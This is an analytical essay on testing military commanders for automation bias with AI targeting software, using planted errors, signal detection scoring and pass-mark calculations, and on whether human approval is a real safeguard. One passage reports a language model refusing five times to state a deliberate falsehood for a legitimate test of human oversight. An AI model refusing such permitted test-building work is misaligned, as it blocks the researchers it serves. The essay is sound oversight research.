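Under the draft standard, an evaluator mixes sound recommendations with faulty ones. The evaluator also needs to know how many faulty ones to include, how to hide them and how many a commander may miss. A planted error is a mistake that the organisers put into an exercise system's output to see whether the trainee catches it. Airports have tested their security staff this way for years, and their results are a useful guide.

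### Fake weapons in airport X-rays

Airport software called threat image projection adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to the X-ray images of passengers' real bags. Officers press a button when they suspect something, and the screen immediately shows whether the threat was fake. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these fake threats, shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years. The software was set to add one to about 3 per cent of bags.

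The officers' scores on the fake threats predicted how well they found real objects, so planted errors can measure more than the ability to spot planted errors. In nearly 1,200 covert tests, people working for the airport tried to smuggle prohibited items past the same officers, who found 79 per cent of the items. An officer whose score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the smuggled item.

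The airport's system also had faults that a targeting exercise should avoid. Officers were better at detecting the fake threats than the smuggled items, perhaps because some of the pictures looked artificial. In an earlier survey at an international airport, officers judged about a third of them unrealistic. Average scores also rose over the four years, either because officers improved or because they came to recognise the pictures. By the end, the scores barely separated good officers from average ones. The data also left out harmless bags that officers wrongly stopped, so an officer who stopped every bag would have had a perfect score.

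### Hay's case for testing at combat training centres

Michael Hay, a research psychologist at the Center for the Army Profession and Leadership, wants the Army to gather its own evidence on how soldiers use AI. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he proposes doing this at the combat training centres, where whole units fight a mock enemy. Civilian experiments cannot reproduce the extreme fatigue, sustained danger and failing communications of combat.

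Hay would vary stress, fatigue and tempo and measure how each changes soldiers' responses to AI. A sleep-deprived unit, for example, might make far more errors than a rested one. The tests would also compare ways of displaying advice, such as confidence scores, ranked lists and colour codes. Hay wants the Army to learn the limits within which leaders can operate safely, just as it designs its tanks to stay within safe operating temperatures. Units would also rehearse with AI that is wrong, unavailable or manipulated by an enemy.

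This would help fill the gap the West Point experiment left on fatigue. But Hay does not specify how many errors to plant or how to score the responses. If two units are compared, the rested one may do better simply because it has a better commander, so it is safer to test the same commanders both rested and tired. A free-running mock battle may produce few decisions with a known right answer, so a centre would need to hold the scored part in a simulated headquarters.

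### One exercise, step by step

The exercise uses a targeting cell, the small team that prepares strikes for a commander's approval. The commander sits with an intelligence officer, a second analyst, an operations officer and a legal adviser. They use their normal software on a closed training network, with recorded data about real places. Each session has 60 cases.

| Type of case | Per session | In three sessions | Right response | Mistake it can reveal |
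|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound target, no danger nearby | 30 | 90 | Approve | Algorithm aversion |
| Sound target, software flags a protected site nearby | 10 | 30 | Reject or defer | Ignoring a correct alert |
| Harmless site that software labels a target | 10 | 30 | Reject or defer | Commission error |
| Sound target, software fails to flag a protected site | 10 | 30 | Reject or defer | Omission error |

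To create a commission error, the organisers choose a place whose purpose they know, such as a dairy, and change the software's label to "fuel depot". They leave contrary evidence, such as video of milk lorries, that the staff can call up before time runs out. To create an omission error, they delete the alert for a clinic but leave the clinic visible in recent images. The software flags other clinics correctly, which gives the commander some reason to think that no alert means no clinic.

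Planting errors in a language model's output requires a different method. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, describe a commercial test they are developing of how well people work with AI. When they instructed a model to state a falsehood, it refused all five times, sometimes with an explanation that would have given the error away. They now let the model reply normally, then use code to insert the error.

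Before anyone takes the test, several experienced officers try each case without the software's label. If they cannot solve it in the time allowed, the organisers drop it, because missing an undetectable error is not evidence of automation bias. The organisers then look for shortcuts by working out, as Peh and colleagues recommend, the best score a person could get without using the skill being tested. Here, a commander who always followed the software would be right in 40 cases out of 60, and would therefore pass if the only requirement were an overall score of 65 per cent. If every planted error came with an old image, a commander could also catch them all just by checking image dates, so some of the sound targets need old images too.

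Each commander does four sessions:

1. Rested, with AI and up to ten minutes per case.
2. Rested, with AI and up to three minutes per case.
3. After a night of broken sleep, with AI and up to ten minutes per case.
4. Rested, without AI and with up to ten minutes per case.

Each of the last three sessions differs from the first in only one respect, so the comparisons show the effects of time pressure, fatigue and the AI itself. Commanders take the sessions in different orders, and the organisers rotate the cases among the sessions, because otherwise practice or an easy batch of cases could be mistaken for an effect of fatigue. If a case takes two and a half minutes, as in the coastal road example, a session lasts two and a half hours and all four take ten hours.

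In the session without AI, the staff present the same kinds of evidence with no label, score or alert. Suppose commanders approve 10 per cent of harmless sites in that session and 25 per cent when software has labelled them as targets. Commanders make the first 10 per cent of mistakes without AI, so only the extra 15 percentage points measure automation bias.

Organisers can vary the software's stated confidence within a session by showing half of the commanders a score of 0.94 for a site and the rest a score of 0.71 for the same site. Any difference in approvals would then be due to the score. But this makes the score meaningless during the exercise, and commanders might conclude that it is always meaningless. The organisers should explain afterwards that they changed the scores, and use the software's real scores when certifying commanders.

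An observer records what the commander asked for, when, and who first raised a doubt. In some cases the commander also gives a provisional answer before seeing the label. This is useful because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, nobody can tell whether a person relied on the AI if their first answer already agreed with it. After each session, the organisers switch the software off and ask the commander to explain a few decisions. Peh and colleagues use similar questions to find people who have handed in work they do not understand.

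### Scoring skill and caution separately

Suppose a trusting commander accepts 90 per cent of the sound recommendations and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, while a cautious commander accepts 60 per cent of the sound ones and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. A test that scored only responses to wrong recommendations would rank the cautious commander far higher, even though that commander also rejected 40 per cent of the sound recommendations.

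Signal detection theory can be used to score separately how well commanders tell sound recommendations from flawed ones and how readily they accept recommendations. The theory assumes that a commander finds each recommendation more or less convincing and accepts those above a certain threshold. Sound recommendations are more convincing on average, but the two groups overlap. Skill, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. Caution, written c, is the position of the threshold, and a higher value means that a recommendation must be more convincing for the commander to accept it.

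The formulas use H, the share of sound recommendations accepted, and F, the share of wrong ones accepted. The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

| | Sound advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting commander | 90% | 30% | 1.28 − (−0.52) ≈ 1.8 | −0.4 |
| Cautious commander | 60% | 5% | 0.25 − (−1.64) ≈ 1.9 | +0.7 |

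The two commanders are about equally good at telling sound advice from wrong advice, and differ mainly in how much evidence they demand. An instructor could tell the trusting commander to demand more evidence, and would not need to teach them to read images. A commander who accepted 60 per cent of the sound advice and 30 per cent of the wrong advice would have a d′ of only 0.8. Demanding more evidence would help that commander much less, because they would reject many sound targets for each error they avoided.

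How cautious commanders should be is a policy question. If six of every 100 recommendations are wrong, the cautious commander accepts about 28 fewer sound targets per 100 recommendations than the trusting one, and 1.5 fewer wrong ones. The extra caution is worthwhile only if a wrong strike is at least 19 times as bad as losing a sound target. The force should decide how much caution it wants for each kind of mission before it sets the pass marks, because otherwise examiners will make that decision.

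Research on civilians suggests that skill is often the weaker part. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When the AI contradicted a person's first answer, people switched to the AI's answer 34 per cent of the time if it was right and 20 per cent of the time if it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.4. This figure covers only disagreements, so it is not directly comparable with those of the two commanders, but it shows that people are poor at telling good advice from bad once they have given an answer of their own.

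The calculation of d′ assumes that sound and wrong recommendations vary equally in how convincing they seem. Buser (2023) explains in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that this assumption fails for X-ray images, where bags with weapons vary more than harmless bags. If wrong recommendations varied more than sound ones to the same degree, a corrected measure would give the trusting commander about 1.6 and the cautious one about 2.2, so they would no longer look equally skilled. A force can test the assumption by asking commanders to rate how sure they are of each decision, which adds a few seconds per case.

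Separating skill from caution would also make Hay's fatigue tests more useful. In a laboratory experiment that Buser describes, an hour of work changed how readily X-ray officers reported threats, but did not make them worse at telling threats from harmless objects. An hour at a screen is much less tiring than a night without sleep. If tired commanders only became less cautious, a rule requiring more evidence at night might be enough. If their d′ fell, they would need rest or a replacement.

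### How many planted errors a fair test needs

Ten planted errors are too few. Suppose a force wants to pass commanders who accept 10 per cent of wrong advice and fail those who accept 30 per cent. If the exercise has ten errors and commanders pass by accepting no more than one, a commander who accepts 10 per cent has a 35 per cent chance of accepting none (0.9¹⁰) and a 39 per cent chance of accepting exactly one (10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹). This commander should pass but fails the other 26 per cent of the time.

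| Wrong advice the commander accepts in the long run | Chance of passing: 10 errors, 1 allowed | Chance of passing: 30 errors, 5 allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 93% |
| 20% | 38% | 43% |
| 30% | 15% | 8% |

With 30 errors and five misses allowed, the test wrongly fails the good commander about 7 per cent of the time and wrongly passes the poor one about 8 per cent of the time. A commander in between still has close to an even chance of passing. The exercise therefore has 30 errors of each kind across its three AI sessions. A single session has only ten of each, so its results can show how fatigue affects a group of commanders but should not decide whether an individual passes.

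These figures rest on three assumptions that are not quite true: every error is equally hard to catch, catching one does not affect the next, and the commander neither learns nor tires. A commander who does not know that the software never looks for clinics may miss all ten clinics in a session, and those ten misses would reflect one gap in knowledge. Using several kinds of protected site reduces the problem.

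The exercise also needs a limit on how much sound advice a commander may refuse. With 90 sound targets and 15 refusals allowed, a commander who refuses 10 per cent fails about 2 per cent of the time, and one who refuses 30 per cent almost never passes. But each added pass mark makes a good commander more likely to fail overall. A commander whose true rate is 10 per cent for each of commission errors, omission errors and refusals would fail at least one of the three parts about 15 per cent of the time. Retaking the failed part with new cases would let nearly all of these commanders pass, but it would also raise a poor commander's chance of passing the commission part from 8 to about 15 per cent.

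Peh and colleagues would reserve automatic failure for mistakes that a competent person working without AI would almost never make. Examiners can identify these from the session without AI. Other mistakes may seem to deserve the same penalty, such as approving a strike on a school in plain view, but automatic failures add up quickly. If three of the 30 errors carried that penalty, a commander who accepts 10 per cent of wrong advice would have a 27 per cent chance of failing on those three alone. If competent officers miss each of the three only 1 per cent of the time, about 3 per cent of those officers would fail.

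Ranking commanders requires many more planted errors. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than chance. Their officers needed an average of 125 fake threats for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. If commanders differed as little as these officers did, 30 errors would give a reliability of only about 0.36. The exercise can therefore separate very good commanders from poor ones, but a force should not use it to choose between two candidates for promotion.

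Writing the cases would take the most work. If each took three hours to build and check, the 240 cases in the four sessions would need 720 hours, or about four and a half months of one person's work. Commanders talk to one another, so the force would also have to replace cases regularly.

### Commanders who expect a trap

A commander who knows that the exercise contains planted errors will look for them. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, measured how much a warning can help. Twenty airline pilots faced the same aerodynamic stall twice in a simulator, once after a warning and once by surprise. To create the surprise, the researchers told the pilots that a new part of the experiment, on spatial disorientation, had begun. They then asked them to rate their motion sickness just as the stall started, so that the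 pilots looked away from their instruments.

The recovery procedure was to push the nose down before levelling the wings. Sixteen pilots followed that order when they expected the stall, but only six did when it surprised them. All of them still recovered safely, and Landman and colleagues note that more thorough training might have protected them against surprise. Commanders decide in minutes instead of seconds, so surprise could affect them less. Even so, an announced test probably makes commanders look more careful than they would be on an ordinary night.

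A force could describe the exercise as a trial of planning speed and hide the planted errors among other problems, such as a lost video link or a late change of orders. This does little harm the first time, but it works less well once officers hear about it, and repeated deception could make them distrust every exercise. It would be fairer to tell all commanders at the start of the year that some exercises will contain errors, without saying which. The force could also warn a random half of them on the day of such an exercise. If the warned half caught 90 per cent of the errors and the others 75 per cent, announcing the test would have inflated the detection rate by 15 points.

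Surprise is also useful in training. In one simulator test, nine of ten pilots who had practised unpredictable, varied failures landed successfully after an unfamiliar combination of faults, compared with two of ten who had practised the same failures in a predictable order.

### Errors that are rarer in service

The software in the exercise is wrong or silent in a third of the cases. The best software in the Air Force's DASH experiment produced sound solutions 97 per cent of the time, so a commander on duty might see only one bad recommendation in 33. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people searching for rarer targets missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. Commanders may therefore catch fewer errors on duty than in the exercise, even if nobody warned them that the exercise contained errors.

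One remedy is to plant errors at a realistic rate. At three errors in every 100 recommendations, an exercise with 30 errors would need 1,000 recommendations, or about 42 hours of work at two and a half minutes each. A headquarters could spread these over six months of routine training, at around 40 recommendations a week, but this would take the commander and the staff about an hour and 40 minutes every week, which is a lot of a general's time. A less time-consuming compromise is to run the concentrated exercise for everyone and the long version for a sample, then use the difference in results to adjust the pass mark.

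Planted errors must stay on a training network with no connection to weapons, even though officers will then know that they are training. Airports plant fake threats during live screening, where an officer who misses a fake bomb puts nobody in danger from it. But if a commander approves a fake target on a live system that sends orders to an artillery unit, people may die.

### Decisions made by a staff

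A single score for the cell cannot separate the commander's performance from that of the other members. The cell may reject a planted error because the second analyst, not the commander, caught it. It may also accept one after the commander asked the right question and received a wrong answer.

To score the commander, the organisers can replace the real staff with trained role players who give every commander the same information. Medical schools similarly train actors to present the same symptoms to every student. The role players answer any question truthfully but do not volunteer a warning. Using them makes the scores comparable but requires four trained people for ten hours per commander. The lack of warnings also makes the commander's task harder than in real life, where a good analyst would speak up.

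The real cell should then do its sessions together, and the organisers should report the result as the team's. They should record how much the members talk as well as what they decide. Hay cites NASA experiments in which flight crews using electronic checklists with automated cues talked less before acting than crews using paper checklists. A cell needs as many planted errors as an individual does, because it makes only one decision per case. Its result becomes less meaningful when members leave, so a force might retest the cell whenever the commander or the senior intelligence officer changes.

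Adding people can increase the share of errors a group misses. Suppose three officers judge a recommendation independently and the majority decides. If each misses 20 per cent of errors, the majority misses about 10 per cent. If each misses 60 per cent, the majority misses about 65 per cent. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* found that pooling judgements generally reduced mistakes, except where individuals were wrong more than half the time. A cell that misses most of the unflagged clinics therefore needs training rather than more members.

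Berger and colleagues tested a different arrangement, in which a person and an AI judged each case separately and a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled any disagreement. This was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, and it needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. But the gain came from accepting more correct AI answers. When the AI was wrong and the first person had disagreed with it, the second person rejected its answer only 47 per cent of the time, whereas people who received its advice directly kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time. For strikes near civilians, it would be safer to defer the strike whenever the person and the AI disagree. The exercise could measure how many valid targets this rule would lose.

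### Software updates and retesting

A certificate records how a commander handled one version of the software. An update may remove the errors the commander learned to catch and introduce others. Peh and colleagues found that adding just six facts to one task's materials cut how often a model made a particular mistake from nine times in ten to four in ten. They treat any change of model as a new form of the test.

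Retesting every commander after every update would be impractical, so engineers could keep a fixed set of cases and run them through each new version. If the software makes the same kinds of mistake at similar rates, the certificates remain valid. If a new kind of mistake appears, commanders who use the system take one extra two-and-a-half-hour session built around it. A language model's answers vary from one run to the next, so the engineers need many runs. To be 95 per cent confident that a given mistake occurs in fewer than 5 per cent of runs, they need 59 runs in a row without it.

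Commanders should also retake the test when they move to a different system, because they may not know how it fails. Otherwise, the force has to choose a retest interval without good evidence of how long resistance to automation bias lasts. It could begin by retesting a random half of its commanders after six months and the rest after 12. If the second group has become noticeably worse at rejecting wrong advice, a year between tests is too long.

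## Whether a trained commander is an effective safeguard

An officer could pass this exercise and still approve bad strikes, because its organisers control conditions that nobody controls in war. They drop cases that experienced officers cannot solve, allow minutes for each decision and give credit for a well-founded refusal. The argument that training makes human approval a real check assumes that similar conditions hold on duty:

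1. The machine's errors reach the commander in a form that he or she can detect.
2. The commander and staff have time to check.
3. The organisation lets the commander say no.
4. The commander's judgement improves on the machine's.

### Can the commander detect the errors?

A commander can clearly detect some errors. If software labels a dairy as a fuel depot but recent video shows milk lorries, a commander who asks for the video can catch the mistake. With other errors, nothing on the screen would give the commander a reason to question the software.

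Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes one such failure in *The Triage Trap*. The paper distinguishes automation bias from the filtering of options. In automation bias, a commander sees several possible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. When software filters the options, it shows one target and the commander can only approve or refuse it.

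For example, a commander wants to stop fuel reaching an airfield. The software proposes striking the depot that supplies it and leaves out the option of cratering the depot's access road. The depot holds fuel, the images are recent and an independent analyst confirms the label. The commander could complete every step of the draft standard and still kill people in nearby houses whom an attack on the road would have spared. A trained commander might ask for alternatives, but would have to know that the list was incomplete. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to require these systems to show competing explanations, other targets or their uncertainty, even when this takes longer.

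Faults in databases are also hard to see. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, relay a former Defense Intelligence Agency target analyst's allegation that records went years without review, although internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. According to the analyst, staff had developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran, and their leaders found this acceptable.

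A commander trained to ask when a target's record was last reviewed would discover that it was overdue. But if most records are overdue, the commander must either refuse much of the target list or accept a risk that training cannot reduce.

Sometimes every source agrees and is wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers with powerful scopes and a machine-gun team all pointed to an approaching enemy. Ramos authorised them to fire, they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. No AI was involved, and Ramos grants that a system able to flag contradictions between sensors might have changed the outcome. An enemy can also create false agreement on purpose. Talbert cites reports of Chinese exercises in which the opposing side fired on decoys and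 lost about half its force.

The first premise therefore holds only for errors that leave contrary evidence within reach. Nobody has published what share of real targeting errors do.

### Is there time to check?

The public record does not show how many people checked the first day's targets in Iran, so the following calculation is only an illustration. It assumes a cell of 20 people, roughly the size that *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports for the 18th Airborne Corps. Each person works 12 hours a day and only checks targets. A commander, who is not one of the 20, also works 12 hours and approves every target. In the last row, everyone is on duty for the hour.

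| Pace | Staff time per target | Commander's time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 targets a day | 2 hours 24 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 342 a day (the average for 13,000 targets in 38 days) | 42 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 1,000 a day (the first day of the Iran war) | 14 minutes | 43 seconds |
| 1,000 decisions an hour (the Army's goal) | 72 seconds | 3.6 seconds |

If opening a target's folder and comparing old images with new ones takes half an hour, 20 people working 12-hour shifts can check 480 targets a day. Checking 1,000 would take about 42 people. The commander's part of the draft standard takes about two and a half minutes per target, so one commander could approve 288 targets in a shift, and four could approve 1,000.

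Those are not large numbers for a military that once had more than 2,000 people behind a single targeting cell. A staff of that size could put 24 hours of work into each of the 1,000 targets. At the first day's pace, the shortage of time comes mainly from the decision to use a small staff, which a force could reverse. But at the pace of the Army's goal, half-hour checks on 1,000 targets within an hour would need 500 analysts and about 42 commanders. Dismissing an obvious mistake takes less time than confirming a target, but a headquarters could not come close to that pace and still check each strike properly.

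The illustration leaves out the work of choosing weapons and coordinating aircraft, which reduces the time staff have for checking. But it also leaves out that staff may have examined many fixed targets before the war, which would leave them less to check.

American legislation is unlikely to settle whether a trained commander is an effective safeguard. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reviews six Senate bills and finds that they do not specify how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs. None deals with the pace of operations.

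### Does the organisation let the commander say no?

A commander has the formal authority to reject any recommendation. Just Security reported in July that the Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to train personnel to question, override or disengage an AI system's outputs. Rejections also count towards the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour.

Commanders face other pressures to approve targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. If a headquarters measures its success by the number of targets struck, each refusal lowers the figure. Talbert warns of operations centres where people say "The AI already checked that", and argues that no screen design can protect judgement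 if exercising it harms a person's career.

Commanders are also more likely to learn about their wrong refusals than their correct ones. If a commander refuses to strike a real missile launcher and it fires that night, everyone in the headquarters knows by morning. If the target was a harmless lorry, nothing happens and nobody learns that the refusal was right. An officer could conclude from experience that refusing only leads to trouble.

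A force can correct some of this by reviewing a sample of refusals once better intelligence arrives and telling commanders when they were right. Larry Lewis, the former adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, rather than in whether a person or a machine decided. No public evidence shows how refusals affect officers' careers, so the third premise is unproven. It is false where superiors have ordered staff to accept a list, as Yuval Abraham's sources say happened with Lavender.

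### Does the commander's judgement improve on the machine's?

Human intervention can make things worse. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots launching from an aircraft carrier. The Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely. The pilots still watch the launch closely and remain responsible for it.

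Targeting could reach the same point for some tasks. If software is right in 97 cases out of 100, as the best tool was in the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment, even a skilled commander may make the final decisions less accurate. Out of 100 recommendations, a commander who rejects 80 per cent of the bad ones and 5 per cent of the good ones would stop 2.4 of the three errors but lose 4.9 sound recommendations. The share of correct decisions would fall from 97 to about 95 per cent.

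That may still be worthwhile, because the commander gives up about two sound strikes for each wrong one prevented. The fourth premise therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as well as on accuracy.

The 97 per cent figure also applies to courses of action, not target identification. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, explains that teams in the experiment planned such things as how a bomber would approach its target or how to move aircraft between bases. A tactically valid plan can still aim at the wrong building. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave operators a starting point. People added value by improving a plan, which a count of accepted and rejected recommendations would not measure.

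The public comparison of humans and software at identifying targets is the early test on tanks. A force would need to repeat it with its current software and trained officers. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require a similar comparison before its ban on certain lethal autonomous weapons could be waived. Among other conditions, the system's error rate could not exceed that of trained human operators.

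However, a commander who is less accurate than the machine can still prevent wrong strikes if he or she makes different mistakes and has different information. For example, the commander may know that a ceasefire is hours away, or that refugees moved into a district last night. This advantage disappears if the commander sees only the machine's summary of its own data.

### Training and its rivals

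Supporters of training can argue that forces have more control over it than over any other remedy. Kahn calls the human in the loop a false comfort, but notes that militaries can shape how people use technology through testing, doctrine and rigorous training. A commander can immediately start asking when an image was taken, without a new contract or law, and this habit also catches mistakes that involve no AI. Whole courses take longer to change. The Cove calls professional military education the slowest part of the system and argues for starting at once for that reason. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also recommend training, but alongside clear human accountability, research on reliability and stricter standards for buying the software.

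Advocates of redesigning the system reply that a well-built screen works on every shift, even when an officer is exhausted or missed the course. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, argues that careful design can reduce most of the problems with AI in complex decisions. Crootof cites the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, where a confusing navigation interface led to a 2017 accident that killed ten sailors. Talbert would hide the software's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgement, and would make it as easy to challenge a target as to approve it. If questioning takes five clicks and approving takes one, people will tend to approve. Talbert acknowledges that such measures require time and staff, and that people under pressure will find ways around them.

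A third group would limit where or how fast forces use AI. A headquarters could cap daily approvals based on the number of qualified people available, for example at 288 for each commander on duty. Sources cited by Axios said Admiral Cooper had told Washington by July that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. A slower start would have delayed strikes on many fixed sites without ruling them out, though some sites might have launched missiles in the meantime.

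The main objection comes from *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, where David Deptula doubts that targeting methods built for counter-insurgency would be useful in a larger war against an opponent such as China, because of the pace and scale of the fighting. Talbert's compromise is to let machines act quickly in missile defence and keep deliberate strikes slow. This is sensible because the target of a deliberate strike, such as a fuel depot, will usually still be there after another half-hour of checking.

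The last group thinks that more AI checking would prevent more errors than human doubt. Albergotti points out that people missed both changes in satellite images and public information about the school at Minab. He says a closer look at the images or an internet search might have prevented the strike. Software that compares images pixel by pixel already exists and could run on every target, but people familiar with the process told Albergotti that reviewers normally request it after noticing an anomaly. Lewis adds that militaries rarely ask for AI features that protect civilians, and so do not get them.

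This proposal would give a commander more time to check each suspect target. If a list of 1,000 targets included ten protected sites, a checking model might flag nine of them and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the other 990, or about 50. A commander who had 43 seconds for each target on the full list could, in the same total time, give about 12 minutes to each of the 59 flagged targets.

But one protected site remains among the 941 targets without a flag, and a commander who relies on the checker will approve it. A random sample of 50 of those targets would have only a 5 per cent chance of including it, but samples taken over many weeks would show how often the checker misses a protected site. The checker also needs separate evidence, because it can't catch an error in an outdated record if it relies on that same record. Models can also fail in ways that people would not. Crootof describes an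 older test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which eight Marines got past a system trained to detect them. Their methods included somersaulting, crouching beneath a cardboard box and imitating a fir tree.

### Which remedies replace training

Most of these measures still need a trained person. Someone has to weigh the competing explanation on the redesigned screen, use the extra minutes a slower tempo provides, or decide how to respond to the checker's flag.

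A few measures can replace training for a particular error. Software could block any target near homes from going forward until someone attaches an image from the past week, so the commander would not have to remember to ask for one. Banning AI-generated nominations for some kinds of target would remove the machine's advice, though people would still make their own mistakes. At the other extreme, a force could let the machine act alone where human correction does more harm than good, as the Navy does during a catapult launch. Better-maintained target records would leave fewer errors for the commander to catch, but would not replace training.

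Suppose an AI system makes 100 wrong recommendations. Contrary evidence is available for 50 per cent of them, and the staff have time to check 60 per cent of those. A trained commander notices 80 per cent of the errors that the staff check, compared with 60 per cent for an untrained one. Both act on their doubts 90 per cent of the time. Multiplied together, these rates mean that the trained commander would stop about 22 of the 100 errors and the untrained one about 16.

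| Conditions | Untrained commander | Trained commander | Added by training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for 50%, time for 60% | 16 | 22 | 5 |
| Evidence for 75%, time for 60% | 24 | 32 | 8 |
| Evidence for 75%, time for 90% | 36 | 49 | 12 |

The last column is calculated before rounding. With better data and more time, an untrained commander stops more errors than the trained commander in the first row. Training also more than doubles its benefit under those conditions. A force that pays for a course while cutting analysts may therefore stop fewer errors overall. The real shares are unknown, and they may affect one another, since a trained commander might demand more time.

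### Who takes the blame

A standard for commanders would also affect who is blamed after a bad strike. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on the lessons of past technological disasters for AI, uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a larger system fails, whether or not that person could have prevented the failure. The term comes from the crumple zone at the front of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash. The paper includes military commanders among the experts who may be blamed this way.

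A published checklist could make this worse. An investigator who finds that the commander never asked for the date of an image has an obvious culprit and may look no further. Crootof blames the institution instead. Crootof writes that the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm and then eliminated their positions. Contractors are protected from product liability, so they do not bear the cost of defects. Crootof wants victims of wartime accidents to receive compensation, partly to give the institution a reason to prevent such accidents.

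The Cove article makes the best case for a standard. Without one, a commander with 90 seconds to decide has to invent a procedure and learns only later whether it was right. In the article's scenario the strike goes well, but the officer still thinks about it for six months. A published standard would tell commanders beforehand what others will expect of them, and those who met it could cite it to defend their decisions.

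However, meeting the standard should not be a complete defence. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) distinguishes following rules from exercising judgement. It also distinguishes traceability (being able to reconstruct how a system reached its output) from accountability (a person having to answer for the result). A perfect log could show that the commander completed every step but ignored a report of children at the site.

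People other than the commander also have duties. Marta Bo, a legal researcher interviewed in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), argues that planners who choose a system's data and settings can breach the duty to take precautions, for example by failing to ensure the data is recent. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, would hold commanders, analysts and technicians to account. It adds that if software helps to assess whether civilian harm is proportionate, the senior people responsible for the risk must know how accurate it is. By contrast, Senator Adam Schiff's bill would designate one accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements. That would prevent people from shifting the blame to one another, but it would be unfair if the designated officer had no control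 over the data or the pace.

The pace also affects how others judge the commander. Woodcock and Dorsey warn that if fast, AI-supported operations become normal, lawyers may come to accept less checking as reasonable. A standard could prevent this by setting a minimum set of checks, or encourage it by treating 43 seconds as enough time.

A standard can therefore clarify responsibility or shift it downwards, depending on whose duties it includes. Besides the commander's steps, it could name the office that must keep target records current, the person who approves the software's settings, and the senior leader who sets the daily number of targets and staff size. If one commander then approved 1,000 targets in a shift, an investigator could use the standard to identify who had made proper checks impossible.
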